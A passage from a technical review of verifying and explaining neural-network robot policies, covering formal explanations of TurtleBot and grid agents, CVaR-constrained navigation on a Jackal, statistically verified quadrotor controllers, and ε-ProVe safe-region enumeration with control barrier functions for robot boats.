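The incremental method finds a minimal explanation quickly, but it would have to try many combinations to find the smallest one. To find the smallest, Bassan and colleagues use hitting sets. Their "reverse" method finds contrastive examples for each step separately and traces each one back through the earlier steps. At step 2 of the toy run, changing feature 3 alone gives (1, 0, 0) and therefore action 2. But feature 3 can't change at step 2 unless it also changes at step 1, so the full contrastive example contains it at both steps. Other examples need no earlier change, and the method discards any that the transitions make impossible. Fixing feature 3 at step 1 hits this example and both examples from step 1, so it is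 the smallest explanation of the whole run.

### How long it takes and how large the explanations are

The team's grid agent moves on a 10 × 10 grid. Its eight inputs are its own coordinates, the target's coordinates, and four sensors that detect obstacles up to two cells away. Its network has two layers of 8 neurons, and the TurtleBot's has two layers of 32. The team recorded 100 runs of each agent and explained each full run and every opening part of it, which gave 931 grid cases and 647 TurtleBot cases. Each step had a time limit of three hours. The table gives average times and sizes for the cases that finished.

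| Method | Grid: seconds | Grid: inputs fixed | Grid: solved | TurtleBot: seconds | TurtleBot: inputs fixed | TurtleBot: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, one-shot | 304 | 33 | 98% | 1,084 | 6 | 91.2% |
| Minimal, separate steps | 1 | 34 | 99.9% | 1 | 24 | 100% |
| Minimal, incremental | 1 | 18 | 99.7% | 764 | 6 | 97.1% |
| Minimum, one-shot | 405 | 14 | 29.8% | 2,228 | 6 | 27.1% |
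| Minimum, separate steps | 4 | 35 | 98.3% | 77 | 17 | 100% |
| Minimum, incremental | 1,396 | 7 | 17.9% | 637 | 6 | 28.8% |
| Minimum, reverse | 39 | 7 | 99.7% | 267 | 5 | 96.8% |

(The "separate steps" rows use minimal or minimum explanations for each step, but the joined result need not be either.)

On the grid, the incremental method took about a second, while the one-shot encoding took five minutes. When looking for the smallest explanation, the reverse method solved almost every case and the one-shot encoding solved fewer than a third. On the TurtleBot, the incremental method was only about 30 per cent faster than one-shot, perhaps because the network is larger and its inputs are continuous. But ignoring the transitions made explanations about four times as large, as one would expect from the repeated beam readings.

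Some of the explanation sizes reported for the grid are hard to reconcile. Two methods that both return the smallest explanation should give the same size in every case they both solve. But the one-shot explanations contain up to 32 inputs and the reverse ones at most 16, even though the reverse method solved nearly every case. The two encodings may have treated the transitions differently, so the speed comparison is probably more reliable than the size comparison.

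The TurtleBot cases also cover only a narrow part of navigation because, as in the earlier multi-step queries, the robot only turns, except possibly at the last step. The explanations come from runs of trained agents, and the study reports no test on a physical robot.

### How often heuristic explanations are right

Most tools for explaining neural networks don't use a verifier. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and treats the model's weights as measures of each feature's importance. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the features. Both are much faster than verification.

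Bassan and colleagues had LIME and SHAP each select as many features as the smallest explanation contained, then checked whether those features formed a valid explanation. For single decisions, LIME's selection was valid in 15 per cent of the grid cases and 20 per cent of the TurtleBot cases, while SHAP's was valid in 2 and 23 per cent. For runs of two or more steps, neither tool exceeded about 2 per cent, and for runs of six or more steps, neither ever produced a valid explanation.

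SHAP's 2 per cent is about what guessing would achieve. The smallest grid explanations have at least five of the eight inputs, and a random choice of five has a 1 in 56 chance of matching a particular set. However, the test is strict because one wrong feature counts as failure, and it also judges both tools on finding sets that force an action, which neither was designed to do.

Anchors and SIS are a fairer comparison because they also look for such sets, using random samples instead of proofs. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, tested them on image classifiers. The sets Anchors chose were sufficient for 25 per cent of handwritten digits, 17 per cent of traffic signs and 3 per cent of everyday photographs. SIS did worse on all three. However, Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the verified method took between two minutes and almost three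 hours.

Heuristic tools can also be inconsistent. *Extending XReason* (2025) ran LIME twice on the same network traffic records and got different feature rankings every time, while SHAP gave the same ranking in both runs.

Still, a heuristic explanation may be easier to use. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) explains a TurtleBot controller with rules, for example that the robot steers harder when an obstacle is closer to straight ahead. Such a rule describes many turns in a few words, while a formal explanation lists the numbers that determined the outcome of one run. However, the rule is not guaranteed to describe any particular turn correctly.

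### What the guarantee leaves out

A formal explanation is faithful by construction, in the sense that the listed inputs force the action, but it is not necessarily the only correct one. In the toy network, {3} and {1, 2} both correctly explain the same action. A deletion test would wrongly dismiss feature 3, because changing it from 1 to 0 leaves the action the same, even though its value of 1 is enough to force that action.

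Like any single-step proof, the guarantee for one decision also holds for the physical robot. A guarantee over several steps depends on the transition relation. If a real TurtleBot turns 27 degrees instead of 30, its readings do not shift by exactly one place, and the proof no longer applies.

The explanations can also be too long to be useful. On the grid, some of the minimal explanations from the incremental method contain 78 numbers. This is partly because an explanation must hold whatever the other inputs are, including combinations that no sensor would ever record. It may have to fix a feature just to exclude one of these combinations. The transition relation removes some impossible sequences, but it doesn't ensure that each set of readings is realistic.

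Researchers have tried two remedies. *VeriFlow* (2024) trains a second model on typical data and uses it to restrict the verifier to similar inputs. The guarantee then depends on how well the second model has learned what is typical, and a robot's most dangerous moments may well be unusual. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, working with images, instead let each free input change only slightly. This suits camera noise, but the guarantee is much weaker because it doesn't cover larger changes, such as those to the many pixels affected when a pedestrian steps into view.

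An explanation also doesn't show whether the action was right. In one eight-step grid run, Bassan and colleagues found that fixing five input values (some of the location inputs at the first step and one sensor reading at the sixth) forced the whole path. The agent would therefore have taken the same path with many other obstacle readings, and it may have learned a route that it follows with little regard for what is in the way. The explanation reveals this, but someone still has to recognise it as a problem.

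### Diagnosing a collision

Formal explanations are probably most useful when an engineer already knows that an action is wrong. Suppose Marabou returns a counterexample to the TurtleBot's forward-collision property. The front beam reads 16 centimetres, the other six beams read more than 20 centimetres, the target is close and straight ahead, and the network chooses "forward". These nine numbers prove there is a fault, but they don't show what caused it.

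The engineer can run the greedy algorithm on this input and let the free features take any value that the collision query allows. The nine queries should be quick. Freeing the beams first makes sense because it shows whether the target alone explains the action.

Suppose the explanation contains only the angle and distance to the target. Whenever the target is in that position, the network then drives forward for every set of beam readings in the query, so it ignores an obstacle when the target is close behind it. The engineer could add training scenes with obstacles in front of nearby targets. If the explanation instead contained eight of the nine inputs, the fault might be specific to this network, and switching to another trained policy could be quicker.

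Contrastive examples show what would have made the robot act differently. If a lower reading on beam 2, just left of centre, is enough to make it turn, the policy may be relying too much on its side beams.

An abductive explanation fixes exact values, but the engineer needs to know how far the fault extends. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes a way to find this out by making larger and larger changes to an input and running the verifier after each one until its answer changes. After retraining, the engineer should run the original collision query again, because the explanation covers only one family of failures.

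Explanations have already revealed that a vision system relied on an unexpected part of its images. *VeriX* (2022) examined a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway, using images from a camera on the wing. The explanations included the white lines, as expected, but also an area at the bottom middle of the image, which engineers can investigate.

### Larger networks

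Each explanation needs many queries, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that even a single certificate becomes harder to obtain as policies grow. Researchers have therefore recently tried to reduce the computation each query needs or the number of queries.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues run most queries on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and replace each output with an interval wide enough to cover the error. If a set of features is sufficient for the small network, it is sufficient for the original. In their example, with features 2 and 3 fixed, the small network puts the chosen class between 31 and 59 and its rival between 12 and 28. The intervals don't overlap, so the two features are sufficient. With only feature 3 fixed, the intervals are 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which overlap, so the result is undecided. The program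 then splits some of the merged neurons, and the intervals shrink to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which proves that feature 3 is sufficient. The method cut the average time by 36 to 56 per cent on three image benchmarks.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many features at once. It calculates how much each feature could help each rival class in the worst case, and adds up the effects. Testing features separately and freeing all those that pass isn't safe. In the toy network, features 2 and 3 would each pass, but freeing both allows (1, 0, 0).

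Suppose the chosen class leads class A by 10 and class B by 20. Freeing pixel 1 could reduce the lead over A by up to 2 and the lead over B by up to 8. The maximum reductions are 7 and 4 for pixel 2, and 3 and 3 for pixel 3. FAME frees pixel 3 and then pixel 1, which together could reduce the leads by up to 5 and 11. Freeing pixel 2 as well would raise the maximum reduction against A to 12, which is more than the lead, so pixel 2 stays fixed. FAME then recalculates the bounds, which are now tighter, and tries to free more pixels.

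On one traffic-sign network, FAME took 7.4 seconds to find explanations with an average of 322 inputs. VeriX+, which Wu, Li and colleagues present in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), took 185 seconds, and its explanations averaged 338 inputs. FAME was faster on all four networks compared, but its explanations were slightly larger on one of them. Because FAME's bounds are pessimistic, it may also keep pixels that an exact verifier could free.

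Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper image network, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME finished, but its repeated search took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. Depending on the configuration, the explanations kept an average of 548 or 783 of the 1,024 pixels, even though each of the other pixels could change by less than 1 per cent of its range. A person would learn very little from a list that long. Large explanations may have another use, however, because Wu and colleagues found that size helps to detect wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs.

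Another approach is to choose a network that is easier to explain. A neural additive model passes each input through its own small network and adds the results. The worst-case effects of different inputs then add up, so FAME's pessimistic bounds on how they combine are unnecessary. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) develops guaranteed explanations for these models. A robot usually needs some interaction between its inputs, since a blocked front beam calls for a left turn only if the left is clear. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to additive models that include such interactions.

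## Measuring safety in simulation and again on the machine: a ground robot and a quadrotor

A proof about a network's inputs and outputs also holds on the physical robot, but it doesn't establish how often the robot will end up in an unsafe situation. Measuring that requires running the robot many times. Two studies from 2026 measured safety in simulation and then put policies on real machines. One tested a navigation policy on a Clearpath Jackal, a four-wheeled research robot. The other trained a quadrotor policy and mapped the starting states from which it flies safely.

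### Limiting the worst outcomes

The Jackal team trained its policy in the Gazebo simulator, in a 10 × 10 metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles, four of them in random places. The policy receives 20 lidar distances, the distance and angle to the goal, and its previous actions. It sets a forward speed and a turning speed. Each time step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle adds a cost of 1, and coming within 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the trip.

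As with the endoscope, training had to keep the cost under a limit, but here the limit applied to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), not the average. At level α, the CVaR is the average cost of the worst 1 − α share of trips. Suppose two policies each make five trips, with these costs:

- Policy A: 0, 0, 1, 2 and 27. The average is 6.
- Policy B: 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The average is 7.

If α is 0.8, the CVaR covers the worst fifth of trips and is 27 for A and 9 for B. Both policies meet a limit of 10 on the average, but only B meets a limit of 10 on the CVaR. The team used a limit of 10 with α = 0.9, which covers the worst tenth of trips.

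Nobody can list every possible trip and sort them by cost, so training relies on an equivalent formula:

CVaR_α(C) = min over u of ( u + E[ max(0, C − u) ] / (1 − α) ).

For policy A, u = 2 gives 2 + (25/5)/0.2 = 27, as before. The best u is a cost that only the worst trips exceed. Training keeps a running estimate of this u and uses it as the budget for each trip. The policy receives the remaining budget as an extra input.

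In simulation, the policy reached its goal in 98.3 per cent of trips. Success fell to 86 per cent when the team set α to 0.1, a setting that averages over the worst nine tenths of trips and so is close to an ordinary average. A rival method that penalised the average cost had a lower average cost, 1.17 against 1.52, but did worse on the team's other safety measure, which is based on reachable sets.

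### From a range of readings to a range of actions

Real lidar readings always contain small errors. A policy's reachable set at a given state is the set of all actions the policy could choose if each input were off by up to a fixed amount, here 0.01.

Suppose the front beam reads 0.60 and the side beam 0.40, each with an error of at most 0.01. One neuron computes 2 × front − side, which lies between 0.77 and 0.83. Another computes front − side, which lies between 0.18 and 0.22. If the speed is the first neuron's output minus the second's, subtracting the ranges gives a speed between 0.55 and 0.65.

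That range is far too wide. The formula simplifies to the front reading alone, so the true range is 0.59 to 0.61. Calculating with plain ranges ignores that both neurons depend on the same two beams. POLAR, the tool the Jackal team used, avoids much of this excess width with Taylor models, which represent each neuron's output as a polynomial in the original inputs plus a small error range. The method works only for compact networks, so the team kept its hidden layers to 26 neurons.

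The result is a range of forward speeds and a range of turning speeds. The team took the lowest, middle and highest value of each and simulated the robot's movement until the next decision under all nine combinations. A state counts as safe if none of the nine movements brings the robot too close to an obstacle on the map. The safety rate is the share of safe states along the recorded trips. The ranges come with a guarantee, but the movement check tests only nine samples, and the team says it does not prove the moving robot safe.

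### What the safety rate counts

The team then ran 500 trips with the Jackal in a laboratory.

| Measure | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Trips that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safe states, all trips | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safe states, successful trips | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Safe states, trips with a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| Width of the forward-speed range | 0.019 m/s | 0.020 m/s |
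| Width of the turning-speed range | 0.087 rad/s | 0.099 rad/s |

The team concludes that the policy kept its safety margins in the real world, even though it completed fewer trips. But collisions became almost five times as common, which most people would call a loss of safety. Both results can be right because the safety rate is calculated over states and the collision rate over trips. A trip has about 90 states, and a single unsafe one can end it.

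The check also covers only the next decision, so states tend to pass it until just before impact. Even in the physical trips that ended in a collision, 91 per cent of the states passed. Each state takes about 2.5 seconds to analyse, so an operator could not use the check as a live warning.

The simulated safety rate of 99.1 per cent is hard to reconcile with its component rates of 99.6 and 94.4 per cent. If 1.7 per cent of trips collided and all trips were about equally long, these should combine to about 99.5 per cent. The physical rates do combine to 99.2 per cent. If the simulated rate was actually 99.5 per cent, safety may have fallen slightly after transfer.

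The safety rate is stable partly because of how the team measured it. Da and colleagues say a sim-to-real comparison needs one metric, applied identically in both worlds. The safety rate meets that condition by predicting each movement with the same simple model of a wheeled robot both times. A delayed motor or a slipping wheel therefore affects the rate only if it brings the Jackal to a worse state, and the check then assumes that the next movement will go as planned. The widths have a similar limitation. The team assumed an input error of 0.01 in both worlds, so similar widths show that the network is about equally sensitive to small errors in both, but not that the real errors were that small.

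The laboratory trips used the same obstacle layout as the simulation but a different robot. The simulated robot was a TurtleBot 3, which is smaller than the Jackal used in the laboratory, so the hardware changed more than the study's headline suggests. Some of the extra collisions may come from the change of robot rather than from the simulator's errors.

### How much a number of trips can show

Suppose a robot completes n independent trips without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

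p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trips without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

Above about 30 trips, 3/n is close enough. The formula is needed because the usual margin of error shrinks to zero when every trip succeeds. The usual margin works well enough for mixed results, but it is wide. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, gives a margin of about 19 percentage points either way for a 90 per cent success rate over 10 trials, and 6 points over 100 trials.

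The Jackal had failures, so the zero-failure formula doesn't apply, but the same reasoning does. Eight per cent of 500 is 40 collisions. The upper bound is about 10.3 per cent, the collision rate at which there would be a 5 per cent chance of 40 or fewer collisions. The lower bound is about 6 per cent, the rate at which there would be a 5 per cent chance of 40 or more. Even the lower bound is well above the simulated 1.7 per cent, so the rise in collisions is very unlikely to be luck.

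These bounds assume the 500 trips were independent. In simulation, the team trained five policies from different random seeds and reported the spread between them. If the physical trips were also divided among five policies, the reported spread of 4 percentage points means some policies collided more often than others. In that case, treating the five policies rather than the 500 trips as the sample gives a wider range, about 3 to 13 per cent.

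We can't infer even this much from the safety rate. Five hundred trips contain perhaps 45,000 states, but neighbouring states are nearly identical, so they provide far less information than 45,000 separate tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) similarly notes that support for a claim about how robot hands handle unseen objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried, however often they tried each one. Support for a claim about unseen rooms would likewise depend on the number of rooms tested, and the Jackal study used one layout.

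Physical runs are expensive, so researchers would like to supplement them with simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to produce valid confidence intervals from a few real runs and many simulated ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that pairing real and simulated runs reduces the number of real runs needed by up to a quarter when their results are closely correlated, but not at all when the correlation is near zero.

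### Widening a quadrotor's operating region

Statistical model checking uses many independent runs to bound the failure rate, and a simulator can supply thousands of them. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) makes this check part of training. Its quadrotor policy receives 12 numbers (position, orientation, and how fast each is changing) and sets the thrust of four rotors 50 times a second. The quadrotor has to reach a target position, with no obstacles in the way, and hover there. It is "safe" if all 12 numbers stay within limits, such as a speed below 5 metres per second in each direction.

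The procedure starts from a region in which a classical linear controller is provably safe, as long as a simplified linear model of the drone is accurate. The region is an ellipsoid, the set of states s with sᵀPs ≤ 1, where the matrix P fixes its shape. The procedure then repeats four steps:

1. Train the network on a set of scenarios. A scenario is a starting state in the region plus a sequence of disturbances. Training uses an evolution strategy: it makes many copies of the network with small random changes to the weights, flies them all in simulation, and moves the weights towards the changes that did best.
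2. Test the network on new random scenarios. Any scenario in which it breaks a limit or scores too low is a counterexample.
3. If there are counterexamples, add them to the training set and return to step 1.
4. If there are none, stretch the ellipsoid a little along one axis and start again with the larger region. If training can't produce a network that passes there, go back to the last one that did and stop stretching that axis.

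The procedure ends when the region cannot be extended further along any axis. It produces a policy, a certified region and a statement that, with 99 per cent confidence, a random scenario from the region has at most a 1 per cent chance of failure.

For 99 per cent confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula for clean trips, and such a test then needs 459 clean scenarios to bound the failure rate at 1 per cent. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) developed the underlying method in *SMC-ES*, which requires a policy to pass well over 1,000 scenarios in a row. The stricter test is useful because the procedure tests a new network after every failure, so there are many chances for a bad one to pass by luck. A policy that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 100 chance of passing 459 scenarios in a row, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000.

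The same paper applied the test to 25 published policies for simulated walking robots, checking only whether they reached an unsafe state, and 6 passed. On the quadrotor, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo tried four policies from ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them failed, with failure rates of 5 to 48 per cent in the starting region. The worst policy was trained with a constraint on its average cost, and it did much worse than the one trained with the same algorithm without the constraint. The quadrotor policy that passed took about 14 hours of computation on up to 1,000 processor cores, and a version trained with sensor and motor noise took about 32 hours.

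### What 6.14-fold and 224.04-fold mean

Curcio and colleagues report a final region 224.04 times as large as the starting one for the quadrotor, and 6.14 times as large for a cart-pole. The procedure tries to maximise volume, and if these figures are ratios of volume, they depend heavily on the number of dimensions. The cart-pole has four dimensions and the quadrotor has twelve. The fourth root of 6.14 and the twelfth root of 224.04 are both about 1.57, so the average axis grew by about 57 per cent in both cases.

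The two regions also have different guarantees. The guarantee for the starting region covers every state in it, provided the linear model is right, while the guarantee for the enlarged region allows up to 1 per cent of scenarios to fail. The starting region makes up only about 0.45 per cent of the enlarged one, so a policy could in principle fail everywhere in the starting region and still meet the 1 per cent bound. Curcio and colleagues also tested the starting region separately, and found no failures in either region.

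In twelve dimensions, most of an ellipsoid's volume lies near its surface. About 72 per cent of random starting states fall in the outermost tenth of the radius, and only 1 in 4,096 falls in the inner half. The test therefore mostly uses hard starts, which is sensible because a drone that recovers from one passes through easier states on its way to the target.

### On the real machines

Before flying, the team tested the linear controller and the two networks, one trained with noise and one without, in a more detailed Gazebo model supplied by the drone's manufacturer. Each controller made three runs, with similar results. The team then used each one to fly the drone between waypoints in a 4 × 4 × 2.5 metre cage, with and without a powerful fan blowing.

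The network trained with noise flew most smoothly and stayed closest to its path in both conditions. The other network was faster but less accurate. The linear controller was slow and failed with the fan on. On the physical cart-pole without the fan, the noise-trained network settled within 85 time steps from every starting position, while the linear controller needed more than 950.

These flights are encouraging, but they can't confirm a failure rate of 1 per cent. Three flights without a failure would still leave an upper bound of 63 per cent on the failure rate. The cage also covers only part of the certified states, and a real drone is hard to start at a random tilt and speed.

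Curcio and colleagues propose using the size of the certified region to judge whether a policy is ready for deployment. Their evidence is that quadrotor policies from the first stage of the procedure, which had small certified regions, failed the waypoint course in Gazebo, while the final policies completed it. The final policies had also trained for much longer, so the comparison doesn't show that the size of the region caused the improvement.

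*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, counts against the proposal. It compared small networks that fly the drone alone with "residual" policies, in which a network adds corrections to the linear controller. The residual policies looked better in simulation, where all ten passed verification, compared with seven of the ten stand-alone networks, and their certified regions were larger on average. They also did better in the manufacturer's Gazebo model. On the real quadrotor, the chosen stand-alone network completed the course, but the residual policies crashed at both control rates the team tried.

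Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller inside the residual policies, which relies on an approximate model of the drone. The disturbances in training and verification were zero-mean random noise. Errors in the model push the drone repeatedly in the same direction, and drawing more zero-mean samples does not test for that. The 1 per cent bound was correct for the simulator but did not hold on the real drone, because the disturbances there came from a different distribution.

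A verified cart-pole policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was also severely unstable on the physical machine. Verification in simulation is therefore useful for rejecting bad policies, but passing it is weak evidence that a policy will work on the physical machine.

### Whether caution explains the difference

Safety may transfer better than task success because staying clear of obstacles at any one moment requires only some spare room, while reaching the goal requires a long series of adequate decisions. A robot that keeps 30 centimetres more clearance than it needs can get a noisy sensor reading or turn late without hitting anything, but the same errors can still delay it or send it the wrong way.

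The Jackal results give this idea limited support. The robot's policy learned to avoid coming within half a metre of obstacles, and nearly all the states in successful physical trips passed the check. But about 40 of the roughly 50 failed trips ended in a collision, so most task failures were also safety failures. The study also gives no physical safety rate for a less cautious policy, so we can't tell whether the stable rate came from caution, the familiar layout, or using the same movement model in simulation and the real world.

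The quadrotor flights show that flying slowly does not by itself make a controller safe. The linear controller took longest to complete the course and was the only one to fail in front of the fan. The noise-trained network was gentler than the other network, but it had also practised recovering from errors, which a slow controller may not be able to do.

A fairer test would compare two policies that succeed equally often in simulation, one more cautious than the other. It would run both on the same robot in several new layouts and count collisions per trip.

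### What the certified region tells an operator

The region makes it easy to decide when the network may take control. Suppose only distance from the target, x, and speed, v, mattered, and the region included every state with a score, (x/2)² + v², of at most 1. A drone 1 metre away moving at 0.5 metres per second scores 0.5 and is inside. At 1.8 metres and 0.8 metres per second it scores 1.45 and is outside, although either value would be acceptable if the other were zero. The real calculation uses 12 numbers but also produces one score, which a small onboard computer can check before every handover.

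A plot of the region is less reliable than the score. Curcio and colleagues plot the region in two dimensions, so a state that looks safely inside it may be outside because of one of the ten quantities the plot leaves out.

The score also doesn't show why the region ends where it does. An edge may mark a physical limit, such as a tilt from which no controller could recover. It may also mark the point where training stopped without succeeding, or where the procedure tried too large a step and discarded an extension that a smaller step would have allowed. An operator would treat a physical limit differently from the other two cases, because more training could move the edge only in those two.

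The region also doesn't show which of the 12 inputs led the network to output a bad command. Engineers could look for the cause in the counterexamples from the last failed expansion. If these all combine a steep tilt with a fast descent, operators could avoid that combination while engineers investigate the fault. The procedure already collects these counterexamples but uses them only for retraining.

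## Robot boats: blocking unsafe moves and detecting faults

The Verona group also works on small robot boats that monitor water quality. A boat is harder to keep safe than a TurtleBot because it keeps moving after its motors stop, and wind and current push it off course. The group's control layer checks each command from the policy and changes any that could lead to a collision. A separate detector compares sensor data with recordings of normal runs and warns when something has gone wrong.

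### Finding the unsafe inputs

The control layer needs to know where the policy fails. A yes-or-no verifier doesn't provide this, because it stops at one counterexample. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, developed a tool called ε-ProVe that divides a policy's inputs into safe and unsafe boxes:

1. Add one output to the network that is negative exactly when the network violates the safety property.
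2. Treat the whole range of inputs as one box, draw n random inputs from it, and run the network on each.
3. If no output is negative, label the box safe. If all are negative, label it unsafe.
4. If the results are mixed, cut the box in two along one input and repeat from step 2 on each half.
5. Stop when no boxes are left, or when the mixed ones are too small to cut further. These stay off both lists.

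The guarantee comes from the formula for trips without a failure. If more than a share 1 − R of a box is unsafe, the chance that n random inputs from it are all safe is below Rⁿ. So if all n samples are safe, at least a share R of the box is safe, with confidence

α = 1 − Rⁿ.

For R = 99.5 per cent, two samples give a confidence of only 1 per cent, while 1,379 samples give 99.9 per cent. If the statement has to hold for m boxes at once, the confidence is (1 − Rⁿ)ᵐ, which means that

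n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R.

For 10,000 boxes, this comes to 3,216 samples per box, only 2.3 times as many as for a single box. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500. Strictly, m should include every box the tool tests, because each test gives a bad box a chance to pass, but in their proof they count only the boxes on the final lists. With 3,500 samples per box, the confidence stays at 99.9 per cent for up to about 41,000 tests, so the undercount may make little difference in practice.

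A "safe" box may still contain unsafe inputs. The team used an exact method to check 252 safe boxes from a small network and found violations in two of them. These made up 0.03 and 0.05 per cent of the boxes' volume, well within the permitted 0.5 per cent. However, ε-ProVe samples every part of a box equally, while a boat following a shoreline may get the same few readings repeatedly. If those readings fall in the unsafe part of a box, the boat will encounter unsafe inputs much more than 0.5 per cent of the time.

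The table compares ε-ProVe with an exact count for a toy network, and with a million random samples for two larger ones.

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Safe share, ε-ProVe | Safe share, comparison | Time, ε-ProVe | Time, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% | 0.4 s | 234 min |
| Robot navigation policy | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% | 61 s | 0.6 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 27 s | 0.6 s |

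Plain sampling is much faster for estimating how much of the space is safe, but it doesn't show where the safe inputs are. ε-ProVe's figure for the safe share is a little low because the method leaves out small boxes that contain both safe and unsafe inputs.

The paper also gives a guaranteed minimum for the share of the safe space that ε-ProVe finds, but this minimum is low for a robot with many inputs. If the safe space consists of boxes at least k times as wide as the smallest allowed box, the tool finds at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of it, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10, that is 64 per cent with two inputs but only 0.7 per cent with 22. The measured results are far better than this minimum.

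### Why exact counting is so hard

Verification, the problem of deciding whether any unsafe input exists, is NP-complete. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) show in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the unsafe inputs is #P-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem in #P, the class that contains the counting versions of problems like verification.

Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". A known construction turns any such list into a ReLU network. Each variable becomes an input of 0 or 1, "not b" becomes 1 − b, and each clause becomes

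y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

where the q's are the clause's three terms. The result is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the clauses. With 50 clauses, its output is 50 exactly when all of them are true.

If we call an output of 50 "unsafe", each solution of the 3-SAT problem corresponds to exactly one unsafe input. A fast way to count unsafe inputs would therefore also be a fast way to count the solutions of any 3-SAT problem, and that counting problem is #P-complete. Listing the unsafe regions is at least as hard, since adding up their sizes gives the count.

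ε-ProVe gets round this by answering an easier question. Suppose a 3-SAT problem has 50 variables and one solution. Only one of about 10¹⁵ inputs is then unsafe, so 3,500 samples will almost certainly miss it, and ε-ProVe will label the whole space safe. Its guarantee still holds, because far less than 0.5 per cent of the space is unsafe. An exact counter would have to find that one input. The team's exact counter had not finished on any of the ACAS Xu networks after 24 hours.

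### One time step of the controller

Marzari, Trotti and colleagues built the control layer in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025). During training, they recorded the states in which the policy collided. They then wrote a safety property for the neighbourhood of each of these states, used ε-ProVe to list the unsafe boxes there, and removed those boxes from the set of states treated as safe.

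When the boat is running, each time step has four stages.

The policy receives 15 distance readings from all around the boat, the boat's position and orientation, and the distance and direction of the target. It outputs a proposed forward speed and turning rate.

**The control barrier function tests the proposal.** This function, h, is positive where the boat is safe, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. For an obstacle at distance D and a required clearance d, it is

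h = D² − d².

The proposal passes if

dh/dt + κh ≥ 0,

where κ is a positive constant. So h may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. If the condition always holds, h never falls below its starting value times e^(−κt), so a boat that starts in the safe set stays there. To work out dh/dt, the controller uses a model of the boat's motion, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)r. Here f(x) is the motion that would happen anyway, such as sideways drift, and g(x)r is the effect of the commanded velocities r.

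Suppose a boat heads straight for a wall 5 metres away, the clearance is 3 metres and κ is 0.5 per second. Then h = 25 − 9 = 16. At speed v, D² shrinks at a rate of 2Dv = 10v, so the condition is −10v + 8 ≥ 0, which limits the boat to 0.8 metres per second. The limit falls to 0.44 metres per second at 4 metres from the wall, 0.05 at 3.1 metres and zero at 3 metres.

**A quadratic program makes the smallest correction.** A quadratic program minimises a sum of squares subject to linear constraints. This one finds a change in speed, v_c, and a change in turning rate, ω_c, that minimise

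v_c² + ω_c²,

subject to the barrier condition for the corrected command. If the policy proposes 0.6 metres per second at 5 metres from the wall, both changes are zero. If it proposes 1.2, the program subtracts 0.4.

**Model predictive control drives the motors.** This last stage can control the boat's speed only through the thrust of its left and right motors. It uses a detailed model of the boat, including drag and buoyancy, to predict how the boat would respond to different thrust sequences. From the sequences within the motors' limits, it picks the one that best balances following the corrected command against using the motors gently. It applies only the first thrust, then repeats the calculation from the boat's new state.

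Bianchi and colleagues describe an earlier design from the group, for an aerial drone, that also had two layers. A planner like the one in the grid-world case chose a course around no-fly zones, and a faster controller below it cancelled out the drone's known physics by setting u = (−f(x) + v)/g(x). Substituting this into dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u leaves dx/dt = v, so the drone follows the planner's command. Any error in the model of f, however, causes an equal error in the drone's motion. The formula can also give a command that needs more thrust than the motors can supply, a problem that predictive control avoids.

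The correction gives an operator an explanation of each intervention, such as "slowed by 0.4 metres per second because of an obstacle 5 metres ahead". The explanation is faithful because it reports the numbers that changed the command. It doesn't explain why the policy commanded a higher speed, which would require a method like the formal explanations of the TurtleBot's actions.

### Results with and without the barrier

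The team tested the controller in a simulated aquatic environment with drift, sensor noise and other disturbances. It used three kinds of policy. Plain PPO received no information about collisions, a second version lost a little reward for them, and a constrained version aimed for none at all. Marzari and colleagues, in their overview of the boat project, give these results:

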